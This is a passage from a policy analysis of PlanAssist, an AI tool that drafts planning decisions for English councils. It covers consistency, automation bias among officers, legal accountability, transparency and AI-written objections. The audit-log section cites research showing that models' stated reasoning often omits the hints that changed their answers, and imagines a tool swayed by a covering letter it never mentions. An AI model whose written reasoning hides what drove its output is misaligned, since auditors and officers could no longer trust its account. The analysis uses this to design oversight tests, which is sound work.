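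The most encouraging result comes from AI agents, which are closer to PlanAssist's design. In *Buildrix* (2026), agents averaged 78 out of 100 on tasks from real building engineering projects, against 84 for human engineers. Each run took nine minutes and cost $0.58 on average. This suggests agents can come fairly close to professional standards on practical work. But an average of 78 could reflect small flaws in every task or disastrous failures in a few, and engineering tasks with reference solutions don't test how well an agent weighs an owner's kitchen against a neighbour's light.

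Developers can avoid some errors by leaving fixed rules to conventional software. *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025) describes a system in which language models extract data from building files and send it to COMcheck, the US energy department's program for checking energy rules. COMcheck always gives the same result for the same data, and a language model interprets provisions that COMcheck doesn't fully cover. Of the language models tested, GPT-4o had the best balance of speed and stability, while smaller ones gave inconsistent results or failed. PlanAssist could use the same approach to check the 45-degree line, but not to decide whether the loss of light is acceptable.

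### Would one tool be more consistent than many officers?

The tool's accuracy should be judged against that of planning officers, who also make mistakes. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court quashes planning permission for 132-flat scheme over misleading officers' report* describes one such mistake. MHCLG Digital expects the tool to make decisions more consistent, and a tool that always looks for conservation areas, local plan policies and design guidance could prevent some oversights.

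Approval rates and appeal outcomes vary widely between councils. IFA Magazine's *Planning permission postcode lottery* (2026) reports that Rotherham approved 66% of applications for renovation work, while five authorities approved all of theirs. In the Gapsense study, inspectors overturned 46.7% of Broxtowe's appealed refusals and 13.5% of North Kesteven's.

Much of this variation may be legitimate, because councils have different policies and receive different proposals. RIBA Journal's *Market analysis what gets planning approval* shows that approval rates are lower where house prices are high, possibly because residents apply political pressure or because developers try to fit more onto each site. Inconsistent record-keeping may also explain some of the variation. Badii and colleagues found that labels for planning applications differ between councils and even between the staff who enter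 them.

Differences between councils also don't show how much officers in the same office disagree. Kiely told the Assembly that, as a team leader, he could tell which officer had written a report. This suggests that officers have recognisable habits, but not that they would reach different decisions on the same extension.

Consistency is valuable, but a consistent tool can still be unfair. Suppose that four metres really is the greatest acceptable depth for the kitchen extension. Officers' answers average four metres but typically miss by half a metre in either direction, while the tool always answers 3.6. A standard measure of error is

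average squared error = bias² + spread²

The officers score 0² + 0.5² = 0.25 and the tool scores 0.4² + 0² = 0.16, so the tool is closer to the right answer overall. But all its errors go against the owner. An owner who wanted 3.8 metres would have a reasonable chance with an officer, but none in any council that followed the tool's recommendation. If the tool's developers discovered the bias, however, they could correct it everywhere at once, which would be much harder with hundreds of officers.

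PlanAssist may not be perfectly consistent either, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If a tool recommended refusing the kitchen extension on 70% of runs, two runs on identical documents would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The ministry could measure this cheaply by running each test application ten times.

Evaluators could also test whether the quality of the drawings affects the result. An owner who can't afford an architect may submit hand-drawn plans, which a model is more likely to misread. Evaluators could submit each extension twice, once with professional drawings and once with accurate hand-drawn ones. If the tool recommended refusal more often for the hand-drawn versions, it would disadvantage poorer owners even though it ran the same checks on everyone.

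## Whether the planning officer remains the decision-maker

PlanAssist's developers expect a planning officer to catch any wrong or biased draft it produces. The government promised in *AI tool to slash planning decision times* that a qualified officer would review and approve every assessment before any decision. Larter and Thacker say the officer reads every line, edits the reasoning and keeps the power to approve or refuse. Maltby and Leow add that officers will use their own judgement where policies conflict.

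MHCLG Digital calls the officer the "key decision maker" and promises that one will always be "involved". Being involved is a weaker standard than making the decision, because an officer who approves a draft after only glancing at it is still involved. The ministry's long-term aim of near-instant processing for routine decisions would also be hard to meet if officers read every line of each draft.

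The tool may also influence the officer before they have looked at the case. Blake writes that it flags policy conflicts before the application reaches an officer, who must then assess each flag. An image that GadgetBond published in November shows an application form with a green stamp reading "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". The image looks promotional, and the officer's real screen may be different. But if officers see the recommendation first, they start the review already knowing the tool's answer.

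### How a draft can sway the officer

Officers will have the power to overrule the tool, but a busy officer with a finished report on the screen may not form a separate view. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough is called automation bias. With the kitchen extension, for example, an officer might never consider the drop to the neighbour's garden because the draft doesn't mention it.

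There do not seem to be any published experiments on planners using PlanAssist. Doctors are a reasonable comparison because they also apply professional judgement to a file of evidence, often in a hurry.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course that taught them to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy on those was about 28 points lower.

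In the trial, trained professionals often failed to correct a language model's mistakes, even though they were free to ignore its advice. The comparison group had correct advice rather than no advice, so the trial doesn't show that doctors would have done better without AI.

Explanations may not help people much in catching an AI's errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 American clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. PlanAssist's citations are easier to check than highlighting on an X-ray, but they can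 only help if the officer opens them.

Making people think before they see the machine's answer has worked as a safeguard. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by replacing ingredients. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait for the suggestion or click to request it. This second group followed wrong suggestions less often, although they still followed some. People also tended to dislike the designs that worked best, which is a problem for a tool that councils can choose not to use.

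The participants weren't professionals and the AI was simulated, so the size of the effect may not carry over to planning. The method would be easy to try, though. PlanAssist could first show the officer the facts and policies it had found, then have the officer enter a provisional view and the main reason for it. It would show its recommendation only after that. An officer who had just visited the kitchen extension could write "too deep, because of the drop in levels" in less than a minute.

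### The price of checking

Thorough checking uses up some of the time the tool is supposed to save. Suppose, for illustration, that PlanAssist makes a serious mistake in 5% of its drafts. Across 151,900 householder decisions a year, that would be about 7,600 bad drafts. If officers caught 90% of them, about 760 would get through, compared with 3,800 if they caught half.

If the better checking took 20 more minutes per case, it would take about 50,600 hours a year, nearly two-fifths of the 130,000 hours that a 58% cut would free at Lambeth's earlier pace. Preventing each bad decision would take almost 17 hours of officer time, which may still be worthwhile when a neighbour would otherwise have to live with the result for decades.

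A more accurate tool would make this checking harder to justify. If only 0.5% of drafts had a serious mistake, preventing each one would take about 167 hours of the same checking. Officers would also go months without finding anything, and managers would probably start to ask why reviews took so long. So a council can't assume that the level of checking it sees in the first month of a trial will last.

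In every case, an officer could read the standard paragraphs more quickly and use the original documents to check the facts that could change the decision, such as the depth of an extension, the ground levels and the constraints on the site. This is probably a better use of time than reading every line with equal care, but it is not what Google DeepMind has promised.

Whether the officer remains the decision-maker also partly depends on how much work it takes to disagree with the tool. An officer can sign a draft they accept, but may have to write a new report if they reject it. The tool would make independent judgement easier if it could redraft the report to reflect the officer's reasons.

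### The officer's legal responsibility

Section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets a council delegate its functions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another local authority. The list doesn't include software, so a council could not delegate planning decisions to PlanAssist under that section. The National Scheme of Delegation now sends householder applications to officers, so an officer is usually the only person who assesses one before it is decided.

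Planning law also requires the council to give full reasons for refusals and conditions. Under the Openness of Local Government Bodies Regulations 2014, an officer who grants permission must record the decision and the reasons for it in writing. When an officer signs a report that PlanAssist drafted, the council adopts the tool's text as its own reasons.

A report drafted by PlanAssist is weaker evidence of what the officer thought. When officers wrote their own reports, a clear paragraph about the neighbour's dining room was a good sign that somebody had considered it, but PlanAssist can write that paragraph before anyone has opened the neighbour's letter.

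If the council refuses an application, the owner can largely avoid this problem by appealing to an inspector. A neighbour who objects to an approval can only seek judicial review, and must apply within six weeks. The court could quash the permission for a legal error, whether it came from the officer or the software.

It would be much harder to prove that the officer had signed the draft without thinking. No court appears to have ruled on a planning decision that a tool like this drafted. In a judicial review, the council's duty of candour requires it to give the court a full and accurate account of how it made the decision, which could include the tool's draft and log. The neighbour can also complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which can recommend a remedy but can't overturn the permission.

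A council is unlikely to be able to shift responsibility for the tool's errors to its supplier. RICS Land Journal, citing a 2024 report by the architects' institute RIBA, notes that software providers are not legally liable for inaccurate output and that all of the liability stays with the practitioner. The article is mainly about surveyors who prepare or review AI-assisted submissions, but a council is also responsible for the planning decisions it issues.

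### When human involvement is meaningful

Data protection law has its own test of whether a person made a decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Article 22 banned most significant decisions made solely by automated means. The new articles allow many more of them, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

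Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Refusing someone permission to extend their home is very probably significant in this sense.

The Act leaves "meaningful" fairly open. Organisations must consider, among other things, how far they reached a decision through profiling, and ministers can add detail in regulations. The Information Commissioner's Office was more practical in its earlier guidance on AI, advising that applying recommendations routinely is not enough. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh it alongside all the available information.

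An officer who visits the neighbour's patio, notices the drop in levels and asks for a shorter extension is clearly involved in the decision in a meaningful way. Another officer who opens the draft five minutes before going home on the last day of the eight weeks, and signs it, has the same formal authority, but it is not clear that their involvement is meaningful.

The rules are stricter for sensitive information, such as health data. Suppose the owner explains in the application that the kitchen extension includes a ground-floor bathroom for a disabled parent. If the council relies on that information, it can't leave the decision to software except in narrow circumstances, such as with explicit consent. A careless sign-off could therefore break the law in such a case.

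When an officer's review is meaningful, the council doesn't have to apply the special safeguards for automated decisions, including telling the applicant about the decision's automated basis. It must still explain in general terms how it uses personal data, but a few lines in a privacy notice might be enough.

### What applicants will be told

Neither the government nor the developers have publicly promised to tell applicants when PlanAssist has helped assess their case, or to show them its draft. MHCLG Digital tells residents to expect faster and more consistent decisions, but doesn't mention a notice on the decision letter or the council's website saying that the tool was used.

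Some councils already expect applicants to be open about their use of AI. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* asks applicants to declare AI clearly where it has had a material role. An owner might therefore have to disclose that a chatbot wrote the heritage statement. No equivalent national rule would require the council to tell the owner if software drafted the refusal.

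An applicant is most likely to find out on appeal that a council used AI. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* requires councils to disclose clearly any use of AI tools. Anyone who uses AI to draft text or produce a summary or analysis for a case must state what the AI did, what checks they made and that they take responsibility for the content. Spellchecking and other routine functions are exempt. Improper use could count as unreasonable behaviour, for which an inspector can order one side to pay the other's costs.

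Councils must also send the inspector the original documents, because a summary might omit a material consideration. If PlanAssist had reduced the neighbour's letter to "concerns about light", the inspector would still see the part about the dining room.

The Planning Inspectorate gives a sample declaration in which a planning agent states that AI was not used to form professional judgements on the merits of a proposal. A council using PlanAssist would find it hard to say the same, because the tool recommends a decision and drafts the reasons for it. An honest declaration would have to explain what the officer did with both.

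The guidance covers only cases before the Inspectorate, which few householder applications reach, so most people would never learn about the tool this way.

A public register could reach more of them. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Neither PlanAssist nor APD appears to have an entry. This doesn't necessarily break the rules, since the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires records only for tools in beta, pilot or full use. i.AI's *Building better planning* still listed the tool as in alpha in September 2026.

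PlanAssist will be the kind of tool the policy covers once it reaches beta. The policy applies to tools that meaningfully assist a decision affecting the public, including those that triage cases, and the government said in its press release that the prototype "triages applications". The policy's examples also include software that summarises comments from the public for officials who then make decisions.

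It is less clear who would have to publish the record. Central government bodies, including MHCLG, must publish records for tools they are "currently using". But councils will use PlanAssist, and the standard is only a recommendation for them. MHCLG could argue that it only funds the tool. That would defeat much of the register's purpose, especially since MHCLG plans to offer the same software to every council in England.

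There are good precedents for publishing a record anyway. Digital Land's *A note on the technology* explains that Extract is exempt because it doesn't assist a decision with public effect, but the team was working on a record regardless. Leeds City Council's *Xylo Core*, a published record for a commercial planning tool, states that the software checks documents, finds relevant policies and drafts sections of reports, which officers review and approve. PlanAssist also recommends whether to grant permission, so the case for a public record is stronger.

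Google's commercial interests shouldn't prevent publication. The UK government tells departments to apply commercial exemptions with care, and says suppliers of tools that affect the public should be comfortable with this level of transparency. A record could leave out details of the model's design and still explain what the officer sees and how the ministry tested the tool.

A register entry wouldn't show homeowners what the tool wrote about their extension. They could ask for it under the Environmental Information Regulations 2004, which cover much of the information councils hold about planning. The council might refuse on the grounds that the draft is unfinished, but it would first have to weigh the public interest in releasing it. The 2014 openness rules might also help. They require councils to make available the background papers on which an officer materially relied, which could include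 an AI assessment that supplied most of the officer's reasons.

### What the audit log can show

A good log would let a reviewer trace a mistake through the case. If PlanAssist had misread the depth of the kitchen extension as three metres, the log could show which drawing the number came from, how it affected the policy check and whether the officer corrected it. It would need to keep the exact version of each policy and drawing, because a link to the council's website might later open a newer document.

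The log is weaker evidence of the officer's attention. It can record that somebody had the floor plan open for 40 seconds, but not whether they read the measurement. It also won't include what the officer noticed on the site visit unless the officer writes it down.

One experiment suggests that Larter and Thacker's "clear chain of thought" could leave out some of the reasons for the tool's output. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave two models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. A log containing only that reasoning would often have left out the hint that changed the answer. Both are older models and neither runs PlanAssist, so the percentages don't apply to it directly.

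Something similar could happen in a planning case. Suppose the owner's covering letter claims that a council officer has already informally supported the extension. The claim might push the tool towards approval, while its written reasoning discusses only light and design. An auditor reading the log would find the argument sensible and see no sign that the letter had influenced it.

The auditor could test whether the claim affected the recommendation by removing it and running the case again. Because a model's answers can vary, the case would need several runs with the claim and several without it. If the tool recommended approval in 18 of 20 runs with the claim and 8 of 20 without it, the claim almost certainly mattered, regardless of the tool's stated reasoning. This test is possible only if the log includes the model version, instructions and documents, and if Google keeps the old model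 version available. The contract should require both for at least as long as people can challenge a decision.

### Records that would show real oversight

In October 2025, an MP asked whether the ministry had tested the reliability, accuracy and bias of AI systems for reviewing planning applications. In *Planning Permission*, a written answer to Parliament, Pennycook (2025) replied that the ministry would develop and deploy its products in line with the government's AI Playbook and the RTPI's code of conduct. The Playbook calls for meaningful human control, but it doesn't set an override rate or minimum review time that would show whether officers exercise it.

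Councils could collect most of the necessary evidence automatically.

| Record | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, separately for approvals and refusals | Whether officers ever disagree with the tool | A low rate may mean that the tool is accurate |
| Changes to the draft's reasoning | Whether officers add their own analysis | Many changes may be cosmetic |
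| Time from opening the draft to sign-off | Reviews too short to be real | An officer may leave the file open during lunch |
| Original drawings and letters opened | Whether officers go beyond the summary | Opening a document isn't the same as reading it |
| Planted errors caught | How well officers check | Officers may learn to recognise the planted errors |

The override rate alone doesn't show how much the tool influences officers. To measure this, officers could record their own decision in a sample of cases before seeing the tool's recommendation. Suppose they disagreed with the recommendation in 12% of those cases, but officers who saw it first overruled it in only 3% of similar cases. The nine-point gap would show how strongly the recommendation influenced them. Some of that influence might be good, if the tool had found a policy the officers had missed, so experienced planners should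 review the cases where the two groups differed.

The most direct test of whether officers notice PlanAssist's errors would be to plant some. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. PlanAssist could occasionally change a measurement or omit a constraint, then reveal the error before the officer could issue a decision. If officers caught 150 of 200 planted errors, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, give or take about six points.

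Officers should know that the council runs these tests, and managers shouldn't rank officers by review time. Otherwise officers may leave files open to look thorough, or make pointless edits to raise their numbers. The trial councils should start collecting these records in the first weeks of live use, before officers get used to the drafts, and repeat the tests six months later to see whether officers still check as carefully.

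## AI-written objections and residents' influence

PlanAssist picks out the main objections from neighbours' letters, so its summaries can only be as good as the letters, some of which are now written by AI.

### How comments count in a decision

An officer has to consider every comment on an application. Buckinghamshire Council's *How we consider your comments on planning applications* says decisions rest on law, policy and material considerations, not on the number of comments. According to Reading Borough Council's *Planning objections*, the volume of petitions or copied letters is not a material consideration, but the planning points in them can be. So 200 letters about house prices would not count against a kitchen extension, while one letter explaining that it would darken a neighbour's dining room could lead the officer to ask for a shorter wall.

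The number of objections can still matter as evidence. If six neighbours separately report that an alley floods in winter, an officer has more reason to believe it than if one does. Six copies of a template letter add much less, and officers can usually spot them. AI makes this kind of repetition harder to spot, because it can turn one person's claim into six letters that don't share a sentence.

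A large number of objections can no longer send a householder application to committee, so residents now have little to gain from a mass campaign against a kitchen extension.

### How many comments AI writes

Nobody appears to have counted AI-written planning comments across England, and much of the evidence is testimony. At the London Assembly hearing that Osley reported, Nissa Shahid of Arup said that residents who once shared a template letter now use AI, and that a generated response costs £99. Shahid said these comments could look impressive but have little substance, and that submissions full of invented material kept coming up in sessions on planning law.

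PlanningObjection.com charges the same price. It is one of two services described in The Negotiator's *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. The other, Objector, charges £45 to scan an application and write an objection based on planning policy.

Mike Kiely asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to object to a neighbour building a house at the end of their garden. Each produced four or five pages that he said "sounded all very good, but complete rubbish". His test shows how easily anyone can generate a poor objection, but it doesn't show how many people send one. A resident who gave the chatbot the drawings and the local plan might get a better letter.

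Shahid's example of a flooded planning service was Greater Cambridge, but its published totals neither confirm nor rule out his claim. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Consultation Statement* (2026) records 8,415 comments on the draft local plan in December 2025 and January 2026, and doesn't appear to count how many were written with AI. That total is below the roughly 9,500 the service usually receives, according to the case study *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning*. The comments may have been longer than before, or Shahid may have been thinking of other consultations.

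Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that a "confirmed AI-driven campaign" produced at least 1,588 objections to a scheme in Manchester, but doesn't name the scheme or say who confirmed that the campaign was AI-driven. *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, in the newsletter Longwall, describes more than 500 emails that one resident sent about new homes in the Midlands. All were apparently AI-written, and they included a 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement.

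*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI seems to have strained a public service. One covers local plan consultations in the UK. The paper includes only cases in which officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI, so it shows that the concern is widespread, but not how much of the extra demand AI caused. Requests had become more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Longer letters may therefore be a more common problem for planning officers than additional letters.

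None of the planning examples clearly involves a householder application. A single-storey extension usually affects only a handful of neighbours, so PlanAssist will probably handle a single four-page letter more often than a campaign of 1,588 letters.

### When AI summarises what AI wrote

Kiely warned objectors that if they bombarded officers with material, the council would put it through AI and get ten bullet points. A resident's real concern could get lost both when a chatbot writes the objection and when the council's software summarises it. Suppose a neighbour tells a chatbot that a new wall would darken the dining room. The chatbot writes four pages that also cover parking, drainage and heritage. The council's software reduces them to a list of ten points, which includes the dining room but doesn't show that it was the neighbour's only concern.

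Longwall reports that one objector to a scheme of 160 homes accidentally sent the council a whole conversation with ChatGPT. After getting a first draft, the objector asked whether there was anything else to add. ChatGPT suggested several new grounds, including heritage and flood risk, that the objector had shown no sign of worrying about. Some of these points may have been valid, and an officer has to consider a valid point even if ChatGPT suggested it.

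Duplicates are another difficulty. Under Colchester City Council's *Guidance for commenting on planning applications*, the council may publish one sample of a mass-produced letter with the number of people who sent it, though an officer considers each copy. That works for identical letters, but AI-written ones can make the same point in different words, so software would have to group them by point. It would also have to keep details that appear only once, since the fifth letter about loss of light may be the only one that identifies the affected window.

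Some objections may come from invented people. Chris de Gruben told the Assembly that he could build AI agents that invent personas and submit comments in their names. In *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist*, Murray describes a property executive who pleaded guilty after using AI to write letters from fictional neighbours of the London nightclub Heaven. Murray calls the letters planning objections, though the case may have concerned the club's licence. Checking names against addresses would catch the crudest fakes.

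Software could find false citations fairly easily by looking up each policy in the local plan and each appeal in the Planning Inspectorate's records. It should then flag the false citation and keep the rest of the letter. The neighbour might cite a policy that doesn't exist and still be right about the dining room, and RTPI's *Are we consulting with people* points out that the council must consider every comment.

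Points that only one person raises are the most at risk. If a summary ranks points by how often they appear, these come last or drop out. Suppose 200 people object to a housing scheme and only one of them knows that the access road floods. An officer who checks a random 20 of the 200 individual summaries has a 10% chance of checking that resident's. A separate list of points raised by only one person would help, provided the software had picked them up. When an application draws only two letters, as a kitchen extension might, the officer can read both.

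### The PlanAI pilots

PlanAssist's developers don't appear to have published a test of its summaries. The closest evidence comes from PlanAI, a separate tool that the University of Liverpool and Greater Cambridge's planners built for consultations on local plans and other planning documents.

PlanAI summarises each comment, and a second AI agent compares the summary with the original and has the summary revised if they differ. The tool then writes an overall report with citations to individual comments. The second agent can also make mistakes, so *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, by Green, Lord and colleagues, goes too far when it says that this design makes it impossible for the tool to invent comments or miss key points.

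In the first live trial, in January 2025, officers summarised 320 comments on three documents in the usual way, and PlanAI summarised the same comments (the number is from Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations*, 2025). The planning service compared the summaries and found no noticeable difference in quality. But the service had helped to develop PlanAI, and Green and colleagues don't mention hiding from the reviewers which summaries came from AI.

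Officers spent 65 hours processing, summarising and responding to the comments, including 18.5 hours on summarising. Cutting the summarising to 16 minutes would save about 28% of the total time.

Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* also includes five pairs of summaries from the trial. The table compares their main points.

| Subject of the comment | Only in the officer's summary | Only in PlanAI's summary |
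|---|---|---|
| Need for a master plan | Nothing significant | A new car park that may add congestion, poor routes through the site, a shortage of hotels |
| Outdated plan for the hospital campus | Nothing significant | A local group had asked for a new framework and not got one |
| A bridge over a ditch for cyclists and walkers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Criticism of the draft's account of the hospital | The section on improving the existing hospital is too thin | Five other criticisms, including an error about two planned hospitals |
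| Support for sports facilities and shops | The changes would make the site more permeable | Nothing significant |

PlanAI kept the bridge over the ditch, a small local point that a summary might omit. In the first two pairs, it also kept more than the officer did. But in the fourth, it left out the only criticism in the officer's summary. Officers may have logged a long submission in several parts, with this summary covering only one. If not, both the officer and the tool missed important points, and five examples are too few to show how often that happens.

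*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that civil servants' own analysis of consultations plausibly also loses information and introduces bias, because people can't reliably process so much text. This is a good argument for software when a council has thousands of comments, but a weak one when an officer has only two letters about a kitchen to read.

The ministry then gave £45,000 to test PlanAI with five more planning authorities, including Greenwich and Hull. MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes the model as bespoke, but Green and colleagues explain that they adapted an existing OpenAI model. A change to OpenAI's model could therefore affect the summaries.

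MHCLG reports efficiency gains of around 90% across the pilots, but only for one part of the process. Some authorities needed two to three weeks to redact comments, format the data and rerun the tool until the results were usable. In Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 people, PlanAI matched some comments to the wrong policies. Some reports also failed at first to distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few. On a planning application, a wrong match could do more harm than a missing count, since an officer checking the policy on neighbours' light might never see a comment about loss of light to a dining room.

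Greater Cambridge added two safeguards that PlanAssist could copy. People commenting on its local plan could opt out of AI summaries, and about 5% did. They could also see an instant summary of their comment and correct it before submitting. For example, a neighbour who saw their objection summarised as "concerns about light" could specify which room and window would be affected.

The PlanAI pilots are only a rough guide to PlanAssist, because PlanAssist works with applications and recommends decisions, while PlanAI doesn't weigh views or recommend anything. Green and colleagues advise using PlanAI only for comments on planning documents, and tell officers to read the original comments when they respond. The University of Liverpool is investigating a version of PlanAI for planning applications.

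### Who gains from AI

Lauren Andres worries that AI will favour people who are skilled in using it. Hannah George, a co-founder of Objector, argues the opposite in The Negotiator, saying that it "levels the playing field" for residents who can't afford planning consultants. George has a commercial interest, but the Local Government Ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, similarly told Peters that AI can help people make complaints when they might otherwise struggle to put their concerns into words.

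For *Public and Stakeholder Consultation on the use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, Green, Lord and colleagues ran focus groups with 10 members of the public and 14 people from organisations involved in planning. Some participants feared that AI would widen inequalities. Others thought it could let people comment in their native language and have their comments translated. Participants from organisations worried more than members of the public that people would stop making detailed submissions if they expected software to summarise them and nobody to read them.

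AI probably narrows the gap between a neighbour with no professional help and an owner with an architect, but it could widen the gap between that neighbour and one who doesn't use AI. A two-line note has the same legal standing as a four-page letter, so how much this matters depends on whether polished writing sways the officer or PlanAssist. The ministry could test the tool by submitting the same concern as a short note, a fluent AI letter and a letter in imperfect English, then checking whether the concern gets the same weight in each draft report.

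Andrew Boff, an independent Assembly member, thought the worry about floods of objections was overdone. Boff said councils had always dealt with petitions, and asked whether this was "like complaining about the weather". Kiely replied that "this all costs money".

Mass opposition is nothing new, as Boff says, but a petition takes less time to handle than separate objections because an officer can read it once, however many people sign it. If an officer took three minutes to read and record each of the 1,588 Manchester objections, the job would take 79 hours, or about two working weeks, and other applicants would wait longer.

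Councils could discourage long or careless comments with fees or similar barriers. Schmitz and colleagues warn that these are quick to introduce but deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. Longwall suggests word limits and a duty to declare AI use, like the one the Planning Inspectorate already has for appeals. This duty might make people check their letters, but officers would find it hard to detect undeclared AI use.

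The Local Government Association has written guidelines for AI platforms. They recommend 800 to 1,000 words for a comment on an application, a footer disclosing that AI helped write it, and no automated mass submissions. The guidelines are advisory, so their effect depends on whether AI companies follow them or councils adapt them for their own websites.

In the longer term, Longwall proposes asking residents structured questions. For the kitchen extension, a form could ask which room would lose light, where its window is and how far away the new wall would be. A neighbour could answer in three lines without AI, and the officer would get more useful information than from four pages of policy. The form would still need a free-text box, because the council might not think to ask whether the neighbour's garden is lower.
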